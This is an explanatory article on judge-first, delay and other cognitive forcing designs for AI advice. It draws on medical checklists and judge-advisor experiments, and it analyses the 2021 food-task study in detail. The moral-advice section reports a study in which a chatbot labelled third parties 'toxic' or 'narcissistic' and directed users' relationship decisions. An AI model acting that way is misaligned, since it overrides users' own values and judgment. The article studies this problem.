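# Judge-first and cognitive forcing designs for AI moral advice

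## What judge-first and cognitive forcing designs are

Cognitive forcing designs are interface features that make a person think at the moment of decision, before or while using advice. An interface that gives AI advice may prompt users for their own view, delay the advice, or require them to do some work with it. In a judge-first design, the user records a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. Most of the research concerns questions with right answers, but people also ask chatbots what they ought to do.

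Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people in the UK moral dilemmas, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a favourite band's concert. In another, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had written two four-sentence pieces of advice for each dilemma. One text on the laptop recommends keeping the promise, for the sake of trust, integrity and the uncle's gratitude. The other recommends taking the better price, lists what an extra $100 could buy, and adds that the uncle "will likely understand your decision as a smart financial move". In the first of the three studies, participants read one of the two texts and then moved a slider between the two options to show which they favoured.

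### Four ways to ask about the laptop

Suppose the seller asks a chatbot. In the usual design, called advice-first, the chatbot gives a recommendation within seconds, with no step between question and answer. The slider study used the same order, with participants reading the dilemma, then the advice, and then making their judgment.

In a judge-first design, users give their own answer before they see the AI's advice. For example, a seller first chooses an option, sets a slider or writes a line such as "I would take the $300 and explain". The seller then sees the advice and can keep or change the first answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of interface in *To Trust or to Think* and called it "update". *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses the terms "human-first" for this order and "AI-first" for its opposite.

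The third version delays the advice. The seller sees a notice that the system is working, then gets the advice after a fixed time, which was 30 seconds in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. The seller doesn't have to write or decide anything during the wait, so some people will think about the uncle and others will check their messages.

In the fourth version, the seller must give a reason for one of the options or answer an objection before the recommendation appears, such as "What if the uncle has already turned down another laptop because of the promise?" Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) built similar prompts for an AI writing tool. The tool drew up a plan and a draft, and users had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft. One set of questions asked them to identify the plan's assumptions, and another asked how the outcome would change if a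 key step were different. In this design, users do their thinking partway through the AI's help, after they have seen the plan.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested a lighter design, "on demand", which hides the advice until the user clicks a button.

| Design | What the user must do | When the advice appears | Can the user skip the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | Nothing | At once | There is no step |
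| On demand | Click a button | On the click | No, but one click is enough |
| Judge-first | Record a judgment | After the judgment | No, though a careless answer may pass |
| Wait | Let the time run | After a fixed delay | No, though the user can do something else meanwhile |
| Reasons or objection | Give a reason or answer an objection | After the answer, in whole or in part | No, though a careless answer may pass |

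The last column describes the strict form of each design. A chatbot company could easily add a "skip" link, which would make the design much weaker. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, a review of ways to correct bias in doctors' thinking, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) describe methods that vary in how forceful they are. Absolute constraints are the strongest, such as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and gentle nudges are weaker still. A request for the seller's opinion is only a nudge if the seller can skip it.

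In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), Ely, Graber and Croskerry noticed that if checklists were optional, doctors would be tempted to use them only when they lacked confidence in a diagnosis, and confidence is a poor predictor of accuracy. Pilots are not allowed to skip their checklists, even on a sunny day at a familiar airport. By the same logic, if the question is optional, the seller who feels surest about the laptop is the most likely to skip it.

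Forcing also differs from displaying information. Both of GPT-4o's texts about the laptop give reasons, but a reader can accept the recommendation and skip them. A reader can also ignore a notice that chatbots make mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues compared their forcing designs with two such displays. One showed an explanation together with the AI's suggestion, and the other added the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Neither required the user to do anything. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation, and cited evidence that people can take the mere presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, and so trust the AI more.

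The boundary of cognitive forcing is not perfectly sharp. Partial explanations, which Ghosh and colleagues describe, come close to it because they leave out some of the AI's rationale and users must reconstruct it. Definitions also vary a little. Ghosh and colleagues define a forcing function as something that compels the user to engage with the task before proceeding. Buçinca and colleagues include any intervention at the time of decision that disrupts quick judgment and so causes analytical thinking. The on-demand button fits the broader definition better, because a user who clicks it at once hardly has to engage with the task. Under either definition, an interface can compel only an action, such as clicking, writing a sentence or waiting thirty seconds, and experiments are needed to find out whether the user also thinks.

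### From checklists to chatbots

The idea of a forcing function is older than AI advice. Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) illustrated it for designers of ordinary objects. Ely and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that pays out only after the customer has removed the card, so that nobody leaves it behind. The checklist came from aviation, where pilots began to use checklists routinely after a Boeing 299 bomber crashed in 1935 because the pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks.

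Doctors adapted these devices to errors of thought. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the emergency physician Pat Croskerry attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking. He proposes strategies that doctors can learn and apply to themselves, some universal and some specific to a known pitfall. Ely and colleagues put such strategies into checklists. The doctor pauses before settling on a diagnosis (a "diagnostic time-out"), asks "Why can't this be something else?", and goes through a list of other causes for the complaint. This is meant to prevent premature closure, the tendency to stop looking after finding an adequate answer. The list becomes a forcing function if the doctor can never finalise a diagnosis without reviewing it.

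Medicine still uses the idea. The review *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* recommends that doctors take a time-out when a patient does not respond to asthma treatment as expected, and ask whether the patient has asthma at all before adding another drug.

Some doctors also practise a judge-first design. Croskerry and colleagues report that certain emergency physicians do not read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and that clinicians who have not yet formed their own impression can discourage patients from passing on another doctor's diagnosis. The review found no published examples of the practice. The reasoning is that, as Ely and colleagues write, a diagnosis acquires "enormous inertia" once somebody has proposed it, and later doctors may fail to consider others. A chatbot's verdict on the laptop could likewise keep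 a person from considering other answers.

The medical results are encouraging but modest. Ely and colleagues acknowledged that they had not formally tested their checklists. Staal, Hooftman and colleagues (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, later pooled 26 studies of tools for clinical reasoning and estimated that the tools can improve accuracy slightly. The setting may be part of the difficulty. A surgical team has a natural moment for a checklist just before the first incision, whereas a diagnosis can stretch over days. Ely and colleagues add that it is harder to tell whether someone has completed a thought than an action. A chatbot offers a natural moment for a checklist, between the question and the answer, but it does not make it easier to tell whether the user has completed a thought.

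Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing from medicine to AI decision support. Earlier researchers had already asked people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation, or had delayed the recommendation. The 2021 experiment compared judge-first, wait and on-demand versions of one interface. Participants who used these versions followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were given only explanations with the suggestions.

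All this work started from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast thinking from slow. Fast thinking (System 1, or Type 1) is automatic and intuitive, and relies on mental shortcuts. Slow thinking (System 2, or Type 2) is deliberate, analytic and effortful. People use fast thinking for most of the day, and Croskerry and colleagues stress that it generally serves them well and that nobody could live without it, but it can produce predictable errors. Applied to AI, the theory implies that users seldom weigh each piece of advice. They form a rule of thumb about how good the system is and follow it, and a forcing design interrupts that rule of thumb. This explanation of error is disputed even in medicine. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of doctors in postgraduate training, notes a controversy over how far mistakes come from haste and how far from gaps in knowledge, which a pause can't fill.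 It is also not obvious that the fast answer to the laptop question, that a promise is a promise, is the worse one.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Forcing designs mainly aim to reduce overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting AI advice when it is right. Buçinca and colleagues could measure overreliance because their task had correct answers. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and one ingredient in every meal had far more than the others. Participants overrelied on the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient and they went along with it.

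A fair test has to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because an interface that simply discourages people from following advice will reduce the first and increase the second. If the advice is mostly good, they will end up worse off.

The laptop case has no established correct answer. Many people will think the seller must keep his promise, while others may think his uncle would gladly release him from it because he is short of money. An experimenter who scored either answer as an error would be taking a side, so overreliance needs a different definition for moral questions, and the literature offers more than one. Landes and colleagues worry about moral deference, which is adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. By that standard, a seller who keeps the promise only because the chatbot recommended it has relied too much on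 the chatbot, even if keeping the promise is right.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) start from the user's own values. They consider an exchange with an AI harmful when it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. They say explicitly that deference is not a problem in itself. The two standards can lead to different verdicts on the same person. A seller who cares a great deal about honesty and lets the chatbot settle the matter in favour of the uncle has deferred, but has also acted on truly held values.

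### Why moral advice raises the question

People ask chatbots for this kind of help. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Elon University surveyed Americans who use AI for personal or social purposes, who make up 27% of adult internet users. Of those surveyed, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one adult internet user in seven. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Many of those questions concerned careers, money or health, so neither figure counts moral questions specifically, though dilemmas like the laptop one are among the kinds of questions covered. Landes and colleagues argue that people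 are far more likely to ask about such dilemmas than about sacrificial ones, in which harming one person would save several.

*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested four language models, all since superseded, on everyday requests for moral judgment. Every reply complied at least in part. Three models tended to offer perspectives and suggestions without a verdict, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion about 65% of the time.

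Some users let the AI make the judgment entirely for them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some in which the AI labelled a third person "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without steering them back to their own values. Severe cases of any kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships or lifestyle. Milder influence is probably much more common, since participants in a study by Landes and colleagues shifted towards whichever side of a dilemma the advice favoured.

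A company considering a judge-first step before moral advice would therefore need to know whether people who have to think first make better use of what they then read, and whether forcing suits moral questions at all. On the first question, the small gains in medicine justify modest hopes, and *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people assign to language models in making decisions, cites work in which forcing made users more inclined to accept a machine's output. On the second, the seller who has just typed "I would take the $300" may read the case for the uncle more carefully, or may read it mainly for flaws.

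## Why judging first, waiting or making an effort should change the use of advice

Psychologists were running judge-first experiments long before people could ask chatbots for moral advice. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced a set-up in which one person, the "judge", makes a decision, hears from an adviser and may then revise the decision. The adviser can be another participant, an expert or an algorithm. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) uses this research as the starting point for its review of AI advisers. Nearly all the judge-adviser research concerns estimates and factual questions, not moral ones.

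A typical experiment is the first one in *Receiving Other People's Advice* by Yaniv (2004). Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, together with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each answer more accurate than average.

### Weight of advice

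Because the judge answers before the advice arrives, researchers can calculate how far it moved the judge. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

Suppose the person selling the laptop marks a slider that runs from −50 (certainly keep the promise to the uncle) to +50 (certainly take the $300). The seller first marks +40. A chatbot then argues for keeping the promise, which the experimenter scores as −50, and the seller moves to +22. The seller has moved 18 points out of a possible 90:

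(22 − 40) / (−50 − 40) = −18 / −90 = 0.2

A seller who stays at +40 gives the advice a weight of 0, one who moves to −50 gives it a weight of 1, and one who stops halfway, at −5, gives it a weight of 0.5.

At +22 the seller still favours the $300. If the experiment had offered two buttons instead of a slider, this seller would count as unmoved. For two-option choices, researchers can report a switching rate, the share of people who give up their first choice after advice against it. If every seller moved from +40 to +22, the weight of advice would be 0.2 and the switching rate would be zero.

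The measure misses some effects of advice. A seller who reacts against the chatbot and moves from +40 to +49 has a weight of −0.1, but researchers usually record that as zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this biases the averages towards finding that people take advice. If the chatbot agrees with the seller exactly, the formula divides by zero, even though the agreement may leave the seller much surer. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that research on advice has concentrated on people's single best guesses and neglected such changes in confidence. To use the measure, researchers also have to decide what number a paragraph of moral advice stands for.

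A bigger problem is that the formula requires a first judgment, so researchers cannot calculate it for people who saw the advice first. To test whether the order matters, they have to compare groups another way, for example by measuring how far each group's final answers are from the advice.

In judge-first experiments, people usually give advice less weight than their own view. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets, with 17,296 participants, and found an average of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true figure may be lower. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* reports that people underused advice in both China and Germany, but less in China, where more of them averaged their own opinion with the advice.

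In the first experiment of *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), participants who had judged first left 52.5% of their answers unchanged. An average of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that most people move about two fifths of the way toward the advice.

Researchers call this underuse because of a statistical argument. If two people know about equally much and err independently, their errors partly cancel, so the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. A weight near 0.5 is then sensible. The argument doesn't carry over to the laptop case, which has no agreed answer to measure errors against. Even for factual questions, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends the habit of discounting advice. People would earn more in experiments if they took more advice, but in ordinary life trusting others too much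 can turn out very badly.

One result in the meta-analysis bears on questions without agreed answers. When people knew nothing about how good the adviser was, they moved 55% of the way towards the advice on subjective or uncertain estimates and 35% on objective ones. The subjective tasks included ratings of service providers and forecasts of stock prices, so this is only weak evidence that people would be as open to advice about a promise.

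### Anchoring and discounting

Anchoring is the simplest reason to expect that it matters whether people judge before or after seeing advice. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, define it as the tendency to adjust too little from a value one has already considered. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, they found that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. Participants were less likely to adjust by a given amount when it was close to the largest adjustment allowed, although they could learn nothing about the answer from that limit. The cause of anchoring is still disputed, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* proposes discarding the current version of the idea that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon.

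If people anchor on whatever comes first, a seller who first marks +40 will finish too close to +40, and one who first reads the case for the uncle will finish too close to −50. Judging first would then reduce the influence of advice, whether good or bad. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that anchoring fully explains why people use advice poorly. In two of their experiments, participants recorded no first estimate and saw five or six pieces of advice at once. They had no single obvious anchor but still used the advice poorly.

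Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel prefer an explanation based on reasons. People know why they hold their own opinion but can't see the thinking behind someone else's, so they give more weight to the view they have more support for. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Yaniv found that students who knew more about history discounted advice more, as one would expect if they could recall more evidence for their own dates. If this explanation is right, judging first should increase discounting to the extent that it makes people collect reasons. A seller who has just listed the overdue rent and the cost of a new laptop has more reasons to weigh against the chatbot's few lines about trust.

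A chatbot can narrow this gap by giving its reasons, which the advisers in most of these experiments did not do. But the reasons may not help. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that advice people saw before judging a trolley dilemma influenced them about as much without an argument as with one.

Discounting can also build up over time. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form a view of an adviser quickly and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Baines and colleagues report that people tend to hold past mistakes against AI advisers more than against human ones. Someone who judges first and finds the chatbot's argument silly may therefore discount its next answer too, even if it is good.

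### Commitment and resistance

Recording an answer may matter even if the person has thought no harder about it. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) asked some participants to write down a first estimate before they received further information. Those participants neglected new information that challenged their estimate, so their beliefs ended up substantially less accurate. The two economists argue that the best explanation is an internal desire to act consistently. In an earlier paper, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) found that people also value consistency in others and that early commitment plays a crucial part in the wish to be consistent.

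If commitment is the main mechanism, people should hold more firmly to an answer they have typed than to one they have only thought of, and more firmly to an answer others can see than to a private one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel did not think commitment could explain their own results, since their participants answered neutral questions about food, alone at a computer, and earned money for accuracy. They added that the wish to be consistent could be powerful when a change of mind threatens a person's self-image or touches deep-rooted political or religious beliefs. Changing one's mind on a moral question often does one or the other. For example, a seller who has typed "I would take the $300" may feel that accepting contrary advice means admitting to greed.

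Users of a judge-first chatbot know that advice is coming, so they may treat their first answer as a draft and feel less committed to it. The effect is probably modest, because in estimation experiments, people who expected advice gave it slightly more weight than those who did not in some set-ups and no more in others.

People can also resist advice because they feel it threatens their freedom to decide, which psychologists call reactance. It is most likely when they didn't ask for the advice and it contradicts what they already think. A shopper in that position may ignore the recommendation or even choose against it. Reactance should be weak in the seller who asks a chatbot what to do. It should be stronger if the seller wanted only help writing a $300 advertisement and the chatbot brought up the promise unprompted. Bailey and colleagues found no difference between imposed and optional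 advice, but fewer than 5% of the studies they pooled had examined optional advice. Reactance would also be hard to see in the older data, because it can move people away from the advice, and researchers usually set the resulting negative weights to zero.

### Waiting and closer reading

A delay gives people time to form a judgment without asking for one. During the thirty seconds, a seller may start to lean towards the $300, and that may be enough to affect how they interpret what follows. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) tested whether people who had not yet committed to a course of action would still interpret new information as supporting their initial disposition. If they do, a wait should work like a judge-first design without the written commitment, at least for people who spend it thinking. Comparing the two designs could therefore show how much recording a judgment adds. If both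 change the use of advice equally, the change comes from forming a view.

The more hopeful possibility is that a prior judgment makes people read more carefully. A judge-first user who disagrees with the chatbot knows that one of them must be missing something and may look for it, while an advice-first user has nothing to compare the advice with. *Seeking advice* offers some support for this from estimation tasks. Its participants could look at as many other people's estimates as they liked before revising their own. When the advice was far from their first answer, they looked at more estimates and gave the advice more weight in their final judgments. Yaniv had found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own answer, but his participants could not seek a second opinion. People may be more willing to accept a surprising view once they have had a chance to check it.

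People who judge advice by their own view can be misled, because agreement proves little when judge and adviser tend to make the same mistakes. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that such correlated judgments distort people's trust in advisers in predictable ways, which depend on whether people learn the right answers. People seldom get such feedback on moral questions. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* that people who think first are also more likely to reveal their view to the adviser. A chatbot that has picked up the seller's opinion from the wording of the question may simply agree with it.

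People who judge first may also notice how unsure they are, and so take advice when they need it. This would help only if they can tell a good adviser from a bad one. In Jaeger's (2012) memory experiments, participants relied on outside hints mainly when their own memory was weak, but they kept treating a source as informative even when it was right only 25% of the time.

### Discernment and general resistance

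These mechanisms can all reduce overreliance, but in two different ways. Closer reading would improve discernment, so that people follow good advice and reject bad advice more reliably. Anchoring on one's own answer, commitment and reactance would produce general resistance, so that people take less advice whatever its quality. Discounting and waiting could have either effect, depending on whether the reasons people gather for their own view are good.

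To separate the two, an experiment needs both right and wrong advice. The figures below are invented for a task with two options, where rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right answer.

| Design and its effect | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct answers if 80% of advice is right | Correct answers if 50% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 90% | 60% | 80% | 65% |
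| Judge-first, general resistance | 75% | 45% | 71% | 65% |
| Judge-first, discernment | 90% | 45% | 83% | 72.5% |

Overreliance falls from 60% to 45% in both judge-first rows, but the rows differ when the advice is right. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, general resistance lowers accuracy from 80% to 71%, while discernment raises it to 83%.

Even an experiment with both right and wrong advice can make people seem discerning when they are not. Someone who answers 70% of the questions correctly alone and ignores the advice will agree with right advice 70% of the time and with wrong advice 30% of the time, a wider gap than in any row except the last. To avoid this problem, researchers can look only at cases in which the advice opposes the first answer. If people switch more often when the opposing advice is right than when it is wrong, they are telling the two apart. An advice-first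 group has no first answers, so researchers can add a group that gets no advice to show what people would have said alone.

### Experiments that compared the two orders

*The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) reviews a handful of studies with human advisers that varied the order of judgment and advice. Sniezek and Buckley used questions about business news with two possible answers, such as whether Americans spend 41% of their food money in supermarkets or in restaurants. Judges who chose before hearing from their advisers gave the most accurate final answers, followed by judges who heard the advice first. Judges who saw only the advice and never the question did worst. When advisers did not contradict each other, the first two groups matched the advice about equally often. The greater accuracy of judges who chose first therefore looks more like discernment than resistance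 to advice. However, the advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so judges had less to lose by disagreeing with them than with an expert.

In another experiment that Joaquin describes, Koehler and Beauregard (2006) asked people to date historical events. Those who saw an adviser's estimate before answering gave answers closer to it, as one would expect from anchoring. They were also more confident that the adviser was right, so seeing the estimate first seems to have changed their opinion of it.

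In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) asked participants to guess the ages of people in photographs. When the advice was a typical guess, participants who saw it before guessing moved away from it, and fewer of them finished close to it than participants who had guessed first. Simple anchoring does not explain this. One possible explanation is that people who start with someone else's number ask whether the true age is higher or lower, and then have to pick a direction. The advice-first group was also more likely to judge the advice unfavourably and to search the photograph for further clues, which fits poorly with the idea that judging first makes people scrutinise advice.

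A further experiment in the series, with 1,232 participants, varied the quality of the advice as well as the order. Some people received a typical guess and others an extreme one, for example that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that the advice-first group moved towards bad advice and away from good advice, while the judge-first group used both kinds better and was more accurate. Joaquin summarises the same work more cautiously, saying that the two orders were similarly accurate over a wide range of advice and that judging first helped when the advice was extreme. Either order was better than no advice.

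Discernment should produce this pattern, but so could a cruder rule. People who had guessed first tended to follow advice close to their own number and ignore advice far from it. That was enough to screen out the errors in this task, because all the bad advice was far from any sensible guess. The rule would fail against advice that was wrong but close. It is also a poor rule for the laptop, because a seller at +40 will find the case for the uncle distant even if it is good.

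Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people made less accurate use of others' estimates when they had first formed their own opinion. In their first experiment, 67 students estimated the calories in various foods. One group gave an estimate, saw five other people's, and gave a final answer. The other group saw six people's estimates but not the name of the food, so they could not form an opinion of their own. The first group's average error fell from 91 calories to 76. The second group's final error was 66, although its members felt less confident. Simply averaging the six estimates gave an error of about 55.

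A person who asks a chatbot about a promise already knows the question, so no chatbot user is in the position of the second group. The next experiment is closer to an advice-first design. Participants knew the name of the food and saw the advice at once, without recording an estimate, and their average error was again 76. Writing down an opinion therefore apparently made little difference, whereas Falk and Zimmermann report a large effect of writing. This is weaker evidence than theirs because the comparison is between two separate experiments. In Joaquin's own test, which used accurate advice from an algorithm on investment decisions, the results also favoured the advice-first order, and the advice improved accuracy only in that order.

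The quality of the advice explains part of the disagreement. Judging first helped most in the age-guessing task when the advice was absurd, and Joaquin found it a disadvantage when the advice was reliable. Experimenters can't sort moral advice into right and wrong so easily, but they can vary the quality of the reasons for the same conclusion. One version might include a false reason for the seller to take the $300, such as that the uncle has already bought another laptop, when the dilemma states that he has not. Another might include a true reason, such as that the seller is behind with the rent. Judging first improves discernment if it weakens the influence of the false reason and leaves that of the true one intact. If it weakens both equally, it has only made people harder to persuade.

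## The 2021 experiment on three forcing designs

Most later work on forcing and AI advice builds on the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. They knew of no earlier intervention designed to reduce overreliance on AI that had been shown to do so. In her doctoral thesis, *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, Buçinca (2025) based more elaborate systems on the result. The experiment concerned food, not moral advice. Forcing made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not make them more accurate overall, a result that people quote less often.

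### The food task

Participants saw pictures of meals and made two choices about each. First they tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, some of which were not on the plate. Then they tried to pick a substitute that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour from a second list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

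The first choice had a clear right answer, but the second depended on a formula. For each possible substitute, the researchers measured the reduction in carbohydrates and the proportion of flavour molecules it shared with the original ingredient, out of all those found in either. The best substitute had the highest harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that is high only if both numbers are high. Few people could work that out by eye, so the first choice is the better test of whether participants noticed the AI's mistakes.

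The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control how often it erred and in what way. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognise that ingredient and recommended replacing the next-highest source, which contained few carbohydrates. The screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could catch an error, such as missed rice, by comparing the list with the picture.

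The experiment had six conditions. In one, participants had no AI. In the two explanation-only designs, they immediately saw the AI's top four substitutes, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour match for each. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low.

The three forcing designs gave the same suggestions and explanations, but not immediately. The researchers expected people who used the on-demand button to engage with the explanation because they had asked for it. They expected people in the judge-first design to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them, and people in the wait design to form a guess during the 30 seconds and then check it against the explanation.

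Each participant answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different condition in each block. The first question in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The researchers assigned conditions at random from a set of nine, which included three exploratory designs that the paper does not report. They recruited 260 people and analysed the answers of 199. They excluded 12 people who had seen only exploratory designs and 49 who, in more than 55% of the questions, had chosen an ingredient that was not on the plate.

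### Results when the AI was wrong

The table gives the main results, combining the two explanation-only designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another. The percentages are averages from a statistical model that accounts for each person having tried two conditions, so they don't always add up exactly.

| Result | No AI | Explanations only | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong:** followed it on the ingredient to replace | – | 64% | 48% |
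| **AI wrong:** chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **AI wrong:** followed it on both choices | – | 30% | 26% |
| **AI wrong:** got both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| **All questions:** chose the right ingredient to replace | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **All questions:** got both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, participants who had only explanations followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. Both differences were statistically significant, and the gains were more consistent among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

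Participants who had to click, judge first or wait still did much worse than people without any AI advice, who chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and forcing restored 19 of them.

The evidence that forcing reduced overreliance comes from the first choice, that of the ingredient. When both choices are counted together, participants followed the wrong recommendation 30% of the time with explanations and 26% with forcing, but the difference was not significant. These rates had less room to fall because many people who accepted the AI's choice of ingredient then picked a substitute other than its first suggestion. Fully correct decisions did rise significantly, but only from 3% to 9%.

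Some of the 48% may not have been relying on the AI. The researchers counted any agreement with a wrong recommendation as overreliance, but a person working alone might have picked the same wrong ingredient. The paper does not report how often the people without AI did so. Such coincidental agreement affects the size of the two rates more than the difference between them.

### No gain in overall accuracy

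Buçinca and colleagues also predicted that forcing would improve performance across all the questions, including those the AI got right, but it did not. Participants found the right ingredient 56% of the time with explanations and 57% with forcing, and the average reduction in carbohydrates was almost identical (35.7% and 35.2%). Both kinds of design were clearly better than no AI.

The paper says plainly that the data did not support this prediction, but its abstract omits that result. The news story *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that forcing improved performance when the AI was wrong, but also omits the lack of an overall gain.

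If forcing helped on the questions where the AI was wrong and made no difference overall, it probably did some harm where the AI was right. The paper gives no separate figures for those questions, but its rounded averages imply that participants with explanations found the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time, and those with forcing roughly 67%. Nobody has tested whether this difference is more than chance.

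Despite this loss, participants seem to have rejected wrong advice more readily than right advice, which suggests discernment and not just general resistance to the AI. Suppose instead that forcing had made some participants answer as if they had no AI and left the others unaffected. To raise the share of right answers from 8% to 27% on questions where the AI was wrong, nearly half of the participants would have had to ignore it. Accuracy over all questions would then have dropped to about 50%, but it was 57%. This calculation uses pooled averages, so it can't establish that participants were discerning.

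Participants missed correct recommendations more often than they followed wrong ones. In 100 decisions with explanations only, they would have followed about 16 wrong recommendations and missed the right ingredient about 21 times when the AI had named it. A person who always accepted the AI's ingredient would have been right 75% of the time, far more often than participants in any condition. Some of the misses may have been carelessness rather than distrust. Forcing does nothing obvious to reduce them, and on these figures they became slightly more common.

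### The break-even point

Reducing overreliance may not improve accuracy. Suppose the AI is wrong in 25 of 100 decisions. If people follow wrong advice 64% of the time, they make 16 errors by following it. If a forcing design cuts the rate to 48%, they make 12, which is 4 fewer. Overall accuracy would still not improve if the design also led people to make 4 more errors on the 75 decisions where the AI is right.

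The other 75 recommendations are right. If the design also makes people reject 4 more of these, the benefit is gone. Four out of 75 is a fall of only about 5 percentage points in following right advice. In general:

break-even fall in following right advice = fall in following wrong advice × (share of advice that is wrong / share that is right)

Here the formula gives 16 × (25 / 75), or 5.3 points. It assumes that people who reject wrong advice find the right answer and that people who reject right advice do not. This is true if there are only two options. The food task had about ten, so a person could reject the AI's wrong ingredient and choose another wrong one.

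The experiment's averages are still close to the break-even point. Forcing raised the number of right answers from 2 to nearly 7 in the 25 decisions with wrong advice, but lowered it from about 54 to about 50 in the 75 with right advice. Overall, the share of right answers rose from 56% to 57%.

The more accurate the AI is, the smaller the drop in following right advice that would cancel the benefit of forcing. If the AI were wrong 10 times in 100, the same 16-point fall in overreliance would avoid fewer than 2 errors, and a 1.8-point fall in following right advice would cancel that gain. If the AI were wrong 50 times in 100, the design would avoid 8 errors, and it would take a 16-point fall in following right advice to cancel them. These examples assume that forcing reduces overreliance by the same amount whatever the quality of the advice. The 2021 experiment could not test this assumption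 because its AI's accuracy was fixed at 75%.

The calculation also counts all errors equally. If following a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as missing a right one, avoiding the 4 errors offsets missing 12 right recommendations, and the break-even point rises from about 5 points to 16. A hospital might then reasonably accept a forcing design even if it did not improve average accuracy.

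### Judging first compared with waiting

The experiment found no significant difference among the three forcing designs on any measure of performance, so it gives no evidence that judging first works better than waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The main tests pooled the three designs, so they also don't establish how well judging first works on its own.

The three designs might still differ in their effects. The analysis of wrong advice covered 663 decisions across five designs. An even split would have given each design about 130 decisions, from about 44 blocks of questions. With so few, the experiment would probably have missed a ten-point difference between judging first and waiting.

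For the judge-first design, the researchers could also have compared how often people changed their answers after right and wrong advice. They don't list this among their measures, and without it, it's impossible to tell whether people who judged first weighed the AI's explanation or mostly kept their first answer.

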